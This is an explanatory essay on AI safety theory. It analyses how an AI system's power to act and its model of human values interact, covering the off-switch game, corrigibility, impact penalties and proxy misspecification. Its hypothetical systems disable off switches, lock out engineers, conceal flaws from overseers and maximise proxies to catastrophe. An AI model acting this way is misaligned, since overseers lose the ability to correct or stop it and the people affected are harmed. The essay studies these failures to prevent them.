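# AI systems' power to act and their ability to model human values: how the two combine into danger

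## The two capabilities, and the motive that connects them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can harm people on a large scale even if nobody has told it to. AI safety researchers, who study such harm and how to prevent it, trace it to more than one cause. A system may have a lot of power but a poor grasp of what people want, or it may predict quite well what people want but act towards some other end. Both can lead to the same disaster, but a fix for one may not work for the other. Telling them apart requires three terms: capability to act, capability to model human values, and motivation.

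Capability to act is what a system can bring about in the world, including against people who try to stop it. A locksmith can open almost any front door, and her skill is the same whether or not the owner has invited her in. An AI system's capability comes partly from skill and partly from access. A mediocre program that controls a city's pumps can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only print text, at least until the brilliant one gains control of the pumps by persuasion or hacking. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the term "advanced capability" for the high end of the scale. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world.

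Capability to model human values is how accurately a system can predict what people want, would approve of and would object to. An experienced waiter can often tell which guest will send the fish back, but whether he minds is a matter of motivation, the third term. Motivation is what a system's behaviour aims at, so it determines whether the system's predictions of what people want steer its choices. A used-car dealer and a friend selling the same car may both know which patch of rust would put a buyer off, but the dealer may lay a mat over it, while the friend would point it out.

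*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing loss-of-control risk involves studying both AI systems' capabilities and their "propensities", meaning how often and why they use capabilities that undermine human control. Determining why requires more than a count of harmful acts, which cannot distinguish a system that failed to foresee an objection from one that foresaw it and went ahead.

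### Three levels of modelling people

"Predicting what people want" covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to cut his monthly spending. The easiest task is to predict what he would object to. He would be furious, for example, if the assistant cancelled his health insurance. A harder task is to predict his considered preference, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts and had time to weigh them. He renews his gym membership every year but hasn't gone since March, and he might drop it if he saw the figures. The hardest task is to predict what he would want after reflecting on his life as a whole, including whether he really wants to be thrifty or just got the idea from his brother.

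*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those that behaviour shows), informed preferences (those the person would have if rational and informed), interests and values. Gabriel asks which of these an AI system ought to follow, but the list also serves as a scale of what a system would have to predict.

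A system can model people's behaviour well and their considered preferences badly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link even though the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values. A recommendation system that predicts clicks almost perfectly may still have learned very little about people's considered preferences.

The usual mathematics shows where the gap comes from. Many machine-learning methods infer preferences from choices by means of a formula that Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise:

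P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected value to that person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The system infers U, the person's supposed preferences, from the choices it observes.

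The formula wrongly treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. People's errors follow patterns. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the wording of an offer sways them. A system that treats these habits as preferences will learn the wrong U. More observation alone does not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simpler models cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to get what they want least. The formula illustrates this, since reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. Gabriel adds the practical limit that choices are informative only about situations people actually meet, so there is the least data on emergencies, where a wrong guess may do the most harm.

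There may be no definite answer to what the man would want after reflection. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that some of those values may not be measurable on a common scale. If so, two careful forecasts could disagree without either being mistaken. Avoiding a catastrophe probably does not require settling what he would want. Gabriel distinguishes the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme. A system can predict that people will object to losing their homes without having a theory of the good life.

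### Trying to do what someone wants, and being wrong

Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, made the best-known attempt to isolate motivation. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment."

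In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because its goal was to get whatever H wanted, and apples were only its best guess. (Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, A was trying to get apples, which H did not want, so A was not trying to do what H wanted.) Better knowledge would make A a better assistant but not, on this definition, more aligned. Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but his own separates the problem of motivation from that of competence.

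An aligned assistant can go wrong by misunderstanding an instruction, overlooking a side effect, or foreseeing a side effect without knowing that H minds it. Even a system that understands people perfectly can overlook a side effect through ignorance of the world. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of an AI agent running a power grid. The agent overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and this causes an outage. The paper classes this as a mistake, as opposed to misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The incapable case is narrower than the paper's category of mistakes. It covers only systems with great power to act that cannot predict human preferences, either at all or in some respect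 that matters.

Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" more broadly than the word suggests. They include a model whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Such a model may easily predict the developer's objection, but it is not disposed to be guided by it.

Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and it is already unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He argues that we can't equate the system's motive with its training objective, just as it would be wrong to conclude that humans are out to maximise reproductive fitness because evolution optimised them for it. The definition is also unclear in edge cases. If A has such a distorted picture of H that it diligently pursues something H would hate, one could call A aligned but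 badly misinformed, or one could say that it is simply pursuing something else. A rough test is to correct A. If A buys apples, learns that H wants oranges, and buys oranges next time, it was choosing based on what H wants. If it keeps buying apples, apples were probably its goal. This test assumes that A can take in the correction.

### Total and partial inability

Christiano remarks that for very low capabilities "it becomes hard to talk about alignment". If an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with them.

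An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives an everyday example. The designers of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, know that its owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba does not. It follows a procedure that usually works, and if a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, it smears the mess across the living room. The Roomba cannot model people at all, and since nothing in it represents what its owner wants, it can have neither good intentions nor malice towards them.

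An AI system that models human values imperfectly can mean well and still make serious mistakes. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a household robot minding hungry children. The fridge is empty, and the robot notices the family cat. It understands that the children need dinner, but not that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, so it could cook the cat while trying to do exactly what the parents want.

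Russell's preferred robot may have the same gap in its knowledge, but it treats its model of the family's preferences as uncertain, so it calls the mother to ask whether it may cook the cat. Christiano expects the same of an aligned assistant, which should weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Even then, it may misjudge when to interrupt. Partial inability is therefore most dangerous when the system cannot tell where its model is incomplete. Every person has such gaps too, which is why the definition of the incapable case requires a gap "in some respect that matters".

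### The cases side by side

Power and understanding both come in degrees, but treating each as high or low gives four combinations. Systems with high understanding also differ in motivation, because a system that can predict what people want may or may not act on the prediction.

| | Low understanding | High understanding, predictions followed | High understanding, predictions not consulted or not followed |
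|---|---|---|---|
| **Low power** | A robot vacuum spreads a mess over the carpet | An assistant books the trip its user had in mind | A chatbot flatters a user who would rather hear the truth |
| **High power** | The incapable case | A powerful system that does what people want | The unmotivated case |

The unmotivated case is a system with great power to act that can predict human preferences but doesn't use those predictions to decide what to do. Failures in the low-power row can be unpleasant, but somebody can usually switch the system off. Real systems will also fall between the columns. One with a partial model of people may be well-meaning, or it may be both ill-informed and unmotivated. The cell that looks like success doesn't specify whose preferences the system follows, and they could be those of someone who wants to poison people.

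### Three controllers of one water supply

Suppose a region puts an AI system in control of its water supply and tells it to cut leakage. Developers already build similar agents for power grids, such as PowerAgent and Grid-Mind. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review that covers these agents, finds that safety in this area still rests mostly on empirical validation rather than formal assurance. Now compare three different controllers that might do the water job. Each finds that the worst leaks are in the district with the oldest mains. Pipes without pressure do not leak, so each shuts the district's valves, and several thousand households lose their water.

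The blind controller has learned from flow rates, pressures and valve positions. Residents appear in its data only as water demand. It cannot predict that anyone would object, because it has no model of people. This is the complete form of the incapable case. In a partial form, the controller's model might predict that households will complain about dry taps but leave out the dialysis clinic in the district.

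The controller that knows what people want predicts that the residents and the clinic will complain. It proceeds anyway because it acts to lower the leakage figure and does not take the predicted complaints into account. Teaching it more about the residents would not help, because knowing what people want does not by itself create a motive to provide it.

The unasking controller could make the same prediction if prompted, but the way it selects valves never prompts it to. It also belongs with the unmotivated case, though its remedy is less certain. Requiring it to forecast objections before closing a valve might be enough if the forecast would change its choice. Otherwise, the requirement would only turn it into the knowing controller.

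Leakage falls by the same amount under all three controllers, so each would pass if judged on task completion alone. The review of grid agents recommends also judging such systems by their behaviour in rare contingencies. The severity of the harm then depends on the controller's capability to act. If an engineer can drive out and open the valves by hand, the district loses water for an afternoon. If the controller can lock the engineer out, or close the valves again faster than people can open them, the district may have no water for as long as the leakage target remains in place.

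Unlike the other three, a fourth controller might let predicted objections guide it. It would shut off the district where the fewest people would complain. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people who have lived with deprivation often reconcile themselves to it and come to expect less, so that district may well be the one that has had bad water for thirty years. This controller predicts complaints accurately and acts on its predictions, but its model still fails to capture what those residents would choose if they knew what the other districts had.

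## How a system that cannot model human preferences could cause a catastrophe

The best-known story of an AI catastrophe is the paperclip maximiser. Someone tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the world into paperclips, killing everyone. The blog Astral Codex Ten retold the story in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) to argue that a system can follow its instructions exactly and still be misaligned.

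It is unclear from the story whether the system knows that anyone would object. If it knows and acts anyway, it belongs to the unmotivated case, and if it doesn't know, it belongs to the incapable case. In the incapable case, the world ends without the system representing that outcome as bad.

### From a harmless goal to a disaster

Suppose a government gives an AI system a large fleet of planting machines and tells it to remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as possible for every dollar it spends. This system has a wider reach than the water controllers, and its goal is fairly sensible.

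The system then searches for a plan. It generates thousands of candidates, predicts the effects of each and scores them by tonnes per dollar. Trees grow fastest on deep, well-watered soil, which people mostly use for growing food, so the winning plan covers a continent's farmland with poplars. A weaker search might have missed this plan and settled for some hillsides. A stronger one is more likely to find extreme plans, and the score doesn't count damage to anything it leaves out. (Researchers have proved for simple models that maximising such a score can use up whatever it omits.)

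A human reviewer would stop on seeing that the plan uses farmland, but the system continues because it doesn't predict that people would object. It may have the relevant facts, including how much wheat the fields yield, that people eat the wheat, and that people die after some weeks without food. But it has never learned that people mind starving. A system that models only some human preferences might predict that the farmers will want compensation and pay them generously, but fail to predict that everyone else will still want the food the land produced.

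Next, the system carries out the plan. When farmers pull up the saplings, the survival rate falls in that area, so the system plants more densely there. When they park tractors across the gates, its machines find another way in. A shutdown command would reduce its total by a great many tonnes, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to prevent one even without a survival instinct, just as it has a reason to prevent a power cut. Stuart Russell's short version of this argument is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote.

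The final step is irreversible harm. People can cut down the poplars and plough the land again, but the next harvest is a year away, and many of them will have starved by then. If the system had planted the trees on only one valley's farmland, the result would have been an expensive mistake.

### Which kinds of power require an understanding of people

In the scenarios so far, the system has won whenever people resisted. Whether a system that cannot model human preferences could win depends on its methods. Carlsmith's examples of advanced capability include scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion, which require very different amounts of insight into people.

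Technical and industrial power requires the least understanding of human preferences. A system that understands a computer's software can often break into it without understanding its owner. Designing a weapon is mostly a matter of physics, chemistry or biology. A system that runs factories can also defeat people if it replaces its machines faster than they can disable them, even if it doesn't know why they are doing so.

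Persuasion requires a much better model of human preferences. To talk a guard into opening a door, a system has to predict what would move that particular guard. To form an alliance, it has to work out what the other side wants and credibly offer it. A system that hides its plan well has to predict which parts would alarm people, so it already has some of the knowledge it is assumed to lack in the incapable case.

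Trade and military strategy lie somewhere in between. Both depend on forecasts of what people will do, but a system can often get these from statistics. It can learn that the roads out of a city fill up when sirens sound, just as it can learn that rivers rise after rain. Money further reduces the need to understand people, because a system with a bank account can hire a haulage firm without knowing why its drivers want to be paid.

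A catastrophe caused by a system that cannot model human preferences is therefore most plausible where people have already put the system in charge of powerful machines, or where it could seize them through technical skill alone. It is much harder to imagine if the system starts with only a text window and a few users. Such a system could try hacking, but it would be very bad at persuading people to give it more access.

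### Easy to notice, easy to trick, and possibly too fast

A system that can't predict objections has no reason to hide what it is doing. The tree planter would put the farmland plan in its monthly report. Such a system is also easy to trick. Suppose its machines skip any field where a sensor detects salty soil. A farmer who works this out can bury salt beside the sensor, and the system won't suspect sabotage, because it doesn't model farmers as having goals. If the readings look odd for the region, it might send a second probe, but only to check for a faulty sensor.

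People can exploit these two weaknesses only if they notice the plan, agree on a response and reach the machines before the harm becomes permanent. Planting a continent takes several seasons, and even a slow government could probably shut the system down in that time. But changing the settings at a thousand chemical plants might take a minute. If the damage takes two hours and people need two days to respond, they can't prevent it even if the system reveals its plan openly.

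This protection is also weaker when the inability is only partial. A system could be a superb negotiator and not know that people care where their dead are buried. It could then deceive people about money, form alliances and bulldoze the cemetery, without realizing that it needed to hide that part of its plan.

### Whether an ignorant system would ask first

A system that is trying to help people but knows little about them might ask before acting, as Russell's household robot does before it cooks the cat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this possibility with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure how good its plan would be. It has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off,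 which has a value of zero.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The expected value of acting at once is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If the robot defers, and she knows what the plan is worth to her and chooses rationally, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The expected value of deferring is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

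Deferring has a higher expected value than acting (−2) or switching off (0), so the robot does not disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad, because the robot can then learn something useful from her decision.

Now suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth +10. It expects her to say yes, so acting and deferring are both worth 10, and it no longer gains anything by asking. If it also thinks there is a small chance that she will press the switch by mistake, it does better by disabling the switch. If the robot is wrong and the plan is really worth −20, she will reach for the switch, and the robot will conclude that she is making a mistake.

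The table shows how this happens gradually. The payoffs are the same, but the human makes the wrong choice a fixed share of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's probability that the plan is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
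| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the robot is 60% confident, it will accept a very unreliable supervisor, but at 99% it requires one who errs less than about one time in fifty, a standard that is hard for anyone to meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume milder errors, made mostly when little is at stake, but find the same trade-off between the robot's confidence and the human's reliability.

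An AI system is sometimes right not to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident system may treat every adult who disagrees with it like the toddler, and refuse to let them switch it off either.

Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows nothing about the human's preferences can't tell which of its possible plans to propose, and the problem gets worse as the number of options grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a "fine balance". A robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

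Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, give the robot a more realistic way of learning. In their running example, it infers how much butter a woman likes in her risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes, and she can't always tell similar recipes apart. They too find that the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. As it sees more of her choices, it becomes less uncertain and has less incentive to defer to her. This is harmless if it has learned her tastes correctly, but dangerous if it becomes confident while its model is still missing something.

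A system with no model of people has no reason to wait for their decision. The robot in the game waits because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that believes the switch goes off at random. If acting is worth 7 and the switch goes off half the time, waiting is worth only 3.5, so the robot does better to act without waiting. The tree planter, likewise, wouldn't ask whether people wanted to keep their farmland, because it would learn nothing about carbon from the answer.

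### Asking about the wrong thing

Even a system that is unsure what humans want, and cares about getting it right, may stop deferring to them. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects a sufficiently capable system to do this.

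*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour that is, and people hope that this uncertainty will make it let them switch it off. Instead, it asks them, learns that they like red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

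Russell replied that an AI would get into this state only if its designers had ruled out from the start any possibility that people want something other than paperclips. If they give it a broad range of hypotheses about what people want, evidence can correct it. He added that a small remaining error might not matter much. If the AI pursues something 0.1% different from what people want, and they get 99.9% of the possible benefit, they will still be far better off than they would have been on their own.

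Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the system is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on something far from human values. According to the essay, the disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observed choices alone can't determine a person's preferences, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view. But their result doesn't show that the remaining error would be large, and the exchange leaves that question open.

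### A rough model might be good enough

Christiano is more optimistic, and his argument doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he considers a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. If she presses the off button, it switches off because she wants it to, whether or not it learns anything from the press about the merits of its plan.

He then argues that such a system could tolerate a lot of error. Suppose a water controller's rough model of the residents exaggerates how much they care about low bills and underestimates how much they care about the taste of the water. The model probably still includes their wish for the controller to understand them better. If the controller acts on its model, it will help the residents correct that model. The corrected model will include the same wish, so the residents can keep improving it with the controller's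 help.

Christiano thinks designers would only have to get close enough to human preferences for the system to help with the rest. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it lands. He thinks the necessary predictions are easy, such as that people don't want a robot to lie to them.

He limits the argument mostly to situations like those in the system's training, and he grants that if a system has to learn to be corrigible, its corrigibility won't protect it against failures of the learning itself. He also expects that some small changes to a system would knock it out of the basin altogether, so designers would have to choose a design for which such changes were unlikely.

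Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, also wants to build corrigible systems but doubts that corrigibility will reliably emerge from an attempt to satisfy human preferences. Suppose the water controller discovers that the engineers don't know how heavily it weighs low bills. If it tells them, they will correct it, and bills will go up. According to its model, the residents want to be able to correct it, but they also very much want low bills. It may give more weight to the exaggerated wish for low bills and not tell the engineers. Harms's own example is a system that overrates happiness and would, by its own estimate, make future people less happy by admitting the flaw.

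This objection seems right about what Christiano's argument leaves out. For a system to be in the basin, its rough model of people must include their wish to correct the system and give that wish enough weight to prevail over the model's own mistakes, which are what people would need to correct. The basin may still be broad, but it excludes some systems with a roughly accurate model of people and all systems with no model of them.

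Harms proposes to make corrigibility the system's only goal, so that no other goal competes with it. He accepts that such a system would build a bioweapon if its overseers told it to, after checking that they understood the consequences. He also worries that as a system learns to be competent, it learns to protect itself from interference, which would push it out of the basin. He doesn't claim to know whether this push is stronger than the basin's pull toward corrigibility, and he has since written that the basin metaphor hides a critical difficulty in his plan.

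### Penalties for changing too much

Asking and accepting correction both require at least a partial model of people. Impact penalties are an attempt to limit the damage without one. The designers leave the system's task as it is but subtract something for the size of the changes it makes:

score = task reward − λ × impact

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Defining impact is the hard part, because a system that only counted physical changes would treat a gust of wind as a large impact.

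Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve other goals. The method, attainable utility preservation, compares the system's prospects after an action with its prospects after doing nothing:

impact(a) = average over goals i of |Vᵢ(after a) − Vᵢ(after doing nothing)|

Vᵢ is how well the system could achieve goal i from then on. These goals don't have to be anything people value. For the water controller, they might be filling the eastern reservoir, keeping pump 7 cool and holding a pressure reading at an arbitrary number. Mending a leak might change its prospects for each goal by one point. Locking the engineers out might improve them all by 30 points, since nobody could then interrupt it. If λ is 1, the repair is worthwhile only if it gains the controller more than one point on its leakage task, and the lockout only if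 it gains more than 30.

The method relies on power being useful for almost any goal. A system that grabs power will therefore receive a large penalty even if the designers picked the goals at random. The penalty also applies to large losses of ability, because the formula counts changes in either direction.

In the discussion under Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Rohin Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood human values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how the AI could recognise a high-impact action before it knew what people valued. He argued that even "reversible" presupposes values, because nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action. If a man knocks over a glass of water and refills it, he has restored everything he cares about, though the water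 molecules are different.

Dai thought that caution could work if the system were only slightly unsure about values, since it could then avoid anything that a plausible view counted as irreversible. If it were very unsure, this rule would leave it with nothing it could do. His example was a person who cares only about reducing suffering and thinks that space colonisation would produce vast amounts of it. For that person, using resources for almost anything other than trying to prevent colonisation might be an irreversible loss.

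Turner replied in the same thread that this was true only in the sense that any hypothesis can be given an arbitrarily long description. He argued that people can always invent values that make a harmless act look momentous, but that a sensible measure of impact needs almost no assumptions about which values are correct. He reported experiments, unpublished at the time, in which penalising changes in the ability to achieve random or simple goals still produced the desired behaviour. He granted that the outcome would probably be worse by the standards of some complex values, but thought the loss mostly negligible, because it would come from the status quo continuing or from something objectively mild.

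Armstrong (2019) made a similar point in *Reversible changes* with the example of a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The robot has done little if the water is ordinary, but something terrible if the water had sentimental value to somebody. A measure that ignores values can't distinguish between the two cases. Turner replied that Armstrong's framing rested on unnecessary assumptions about how to solve the problem. Designers can give extra weight to particular things, such as the contents of the bucket, but they must first know which things to protect.

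Turner's reply is strongest for the disasters that matter most here. Taking over a continent's farmland, or locking out everyone who might interfere, would change what the system could do in so many ways that measuring its ability to achieve a random set of goals would probably reveal the change. Dai and Armstrong are more convincing about quieter harms. If the water controller shuts the valves to one district, it can reopen them at any time, so its own future options hardly change. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the dialysis patients die. Much also depends on λ. If it is too high, the system does nothing useful, and if it is too low, a large enough reward for causing a catastrophe will outweigh the penalty.

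### The Boeing 737 MAX as a real example

*A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People*, a July 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed a case from aviation. Boeing had fitted its 737 MAX with MCAS, an automatic system that tilted the nose down when it seemed too high, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. On two flights, faulty sensors indicated that the nose was too high when it wasn't, so MCAS tilted it towards the ground. The pilots, who lacked proper training in how to stop the system, couldn't do so, and more than 300 people died.

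The post's author considers MCAS aligned because it did what its designers intended with the data it received. This is doubtful, because Christiano's definition requires a system to be trying to do what someone wants, and MCAS, like the Roomba, followed a fixed procedure that did not represent anyone's wishes. One reader objected that if a car counts as an aligned system that kills people, people already accept such systems. The author grants that MCAS was not an AI, but replies that Boeing could have built it with a neural network.

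Even if MCAS had used a neural network, it would be a poor example of a system that causes harm because it cannot model human preferences. It was wrong about the angle of the aircraft. With a perfect model of what the passengers wanted and the same false reading, it would still have tilted the nose down to save them from a stall. MCAS also did not search for plans, so we cannot learn from the crashes what happens to values missing from the score that a powerful search maximizes.

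The crashes are a real example of the later steps, in which a machine does something lethal and the people who can see what is happening cannot stop it in time. They also resemble the version of the off-switch game in which the robot treats the human's decision as no more informative than a lightning strike. The pilots' struggle to raise the nose was good evidence that something was wrong, but MCAS had no way to use that evidence.

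## What happens when power to act outgrows the model of human values

The tree planter was scored on tonnes of carbon dioxide per dollar. This score was a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people value. A proxy is only as good as the designers' model of human values. The harm from an error in the proxy depends on how far the system can push the score.

Suppose a controller divides ten units of water a day between a region's farms, which get *a*, and its homes, which get *b*. The true value of a split to the region's residents is ln *a* + ln *b*, so halving either supply always lowers the value by 0.69, however little is left. The best split is five units each, but at the start the farms get two and the homes get eight. The designers forgot about the homes, so the controller's proxy for value is ln *a* alone. The controller's power is the amount of water it can redirect.

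| Units redirected | Farms, homes | Proxy (ln a) | True value (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 9, 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 7.9 | 9.9, 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

A weak controller does some good because the farms were short of water, and nobody judging by its results would suspect the proxy. A stronger one continues past the best split. In the last step, the proxy rises by less than 0.1 while true value falls by 2.2. The controller can keep halving the homes' supply indefinitely, and each halving lowers true value by 0.69.

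If the designers include the homes but give them half their proper weight, the proxy becomes ln a + 0.5 ln b. The controller then stops near (6.67, 3.33), where true value is 3.10, only 0.12 below the best possible. Extra power does no further harm, because redirecting more water would lower the controller's own score. Even if the region found a hundred times as much water, the loss would still be 0.12. In this example, the loss keeps growing with power only when the proxy leaves the homes out entirely.

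### The theorem on omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the result about missing values. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A human gives a robot a fixed proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then raises the proxy as far as the limits allow, by any method.

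If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. As long as any of it is left, the robot can give up a little more and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. But the main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push true value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

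One condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. This would fail if the value of the water were simply a + b. Each unit the farms gained would then make up for a unit the homes lost, and every split would be worth ten. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to matter. If a fixed pipe guaranteed the homes one unit, the controller would have to stop at (9, 1), where true value is 2.20. (The original water example meets both conditions if each supply is measured by its logarithm, which has no lower limit.)

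Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that ranks online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. When the proxy is revenue and engagement quality, total value rises, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss.

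They also show that the human can avoid the loss by replacing the proxy at regular intervals. At the start of the water example, an extra unit is worth about four times as much to the farms as to the homes, so "more water for the farms" is a good instruction. At (5, 5) it no longer is, and somebody has to change it. Replacing the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't interfere with the updates, and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. A faster robot therefore needs either more frequent updates or a better proxy.

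The theorem is about what the robot maximises, not what it knows, so it applies whether the robot is unable to model human values or is not motivated to act on them.

### When the proxy includes everything but weighs it wrongly

The half-weight controller makes misweighting look safer than it is, because its proxy is off by only a factor of two. If the homes get a tenth of their proper weight, true value ends at 2.11. If they get a hundredth, it ends at −0.02, about as bad as the last row of the table.

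*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point. It studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy at least leads to an outcome in which people couldn't have more of one attribute without having less of another. But some of those outcomes may be terrible, such as the split in the water example that leaves the homes a thousandth of a unit. For each terrible outcome, some proxy of this kind leads a powerful enough system to it. The paper gives the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

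Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could rule out a bad proxy. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. It agrees with the humans about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this agent, and a powerful optimiser would choose the collision. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that even a test with a tiny tolerance can pass a catastrophic proxy, because the disagreement can be confined to a very small region around the worst outcome. These proofs show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and Cross and colleagues concede that the proxy in their proof is not very natural.

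Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about likelihood. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied a vast amount of information about their values. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only some outcomes. The designers don't know which, so their proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be within reach. The minimum amount of information, in bits, is

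information ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

Here p is the chance that a given outcome is within reach, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, and v is how often the designers want the result to be safe. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

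The bound depends heavily on these inputs. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is within reach, and the designers want a safe result half the time, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, less than an ordinary photograph. The argument therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But human values probably have more structure than that. Somebody who learns that people hate losing their homes to a flood can guess that they would also hate losing them to a fire.

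In the same model, an agent that acts at random is safe, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a small amount of information about values can be useful if the agent's optimisation is limited. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and the second row of the water table is an example. They do not settle how much updating the proxy during use would help.

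### Measuring overoptimisation

Developers of language models have used proxies of this kind for years. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimisation means continuing this process until the answers get worse by human standards while their scores still rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, contains the best-known measurements of this effect.

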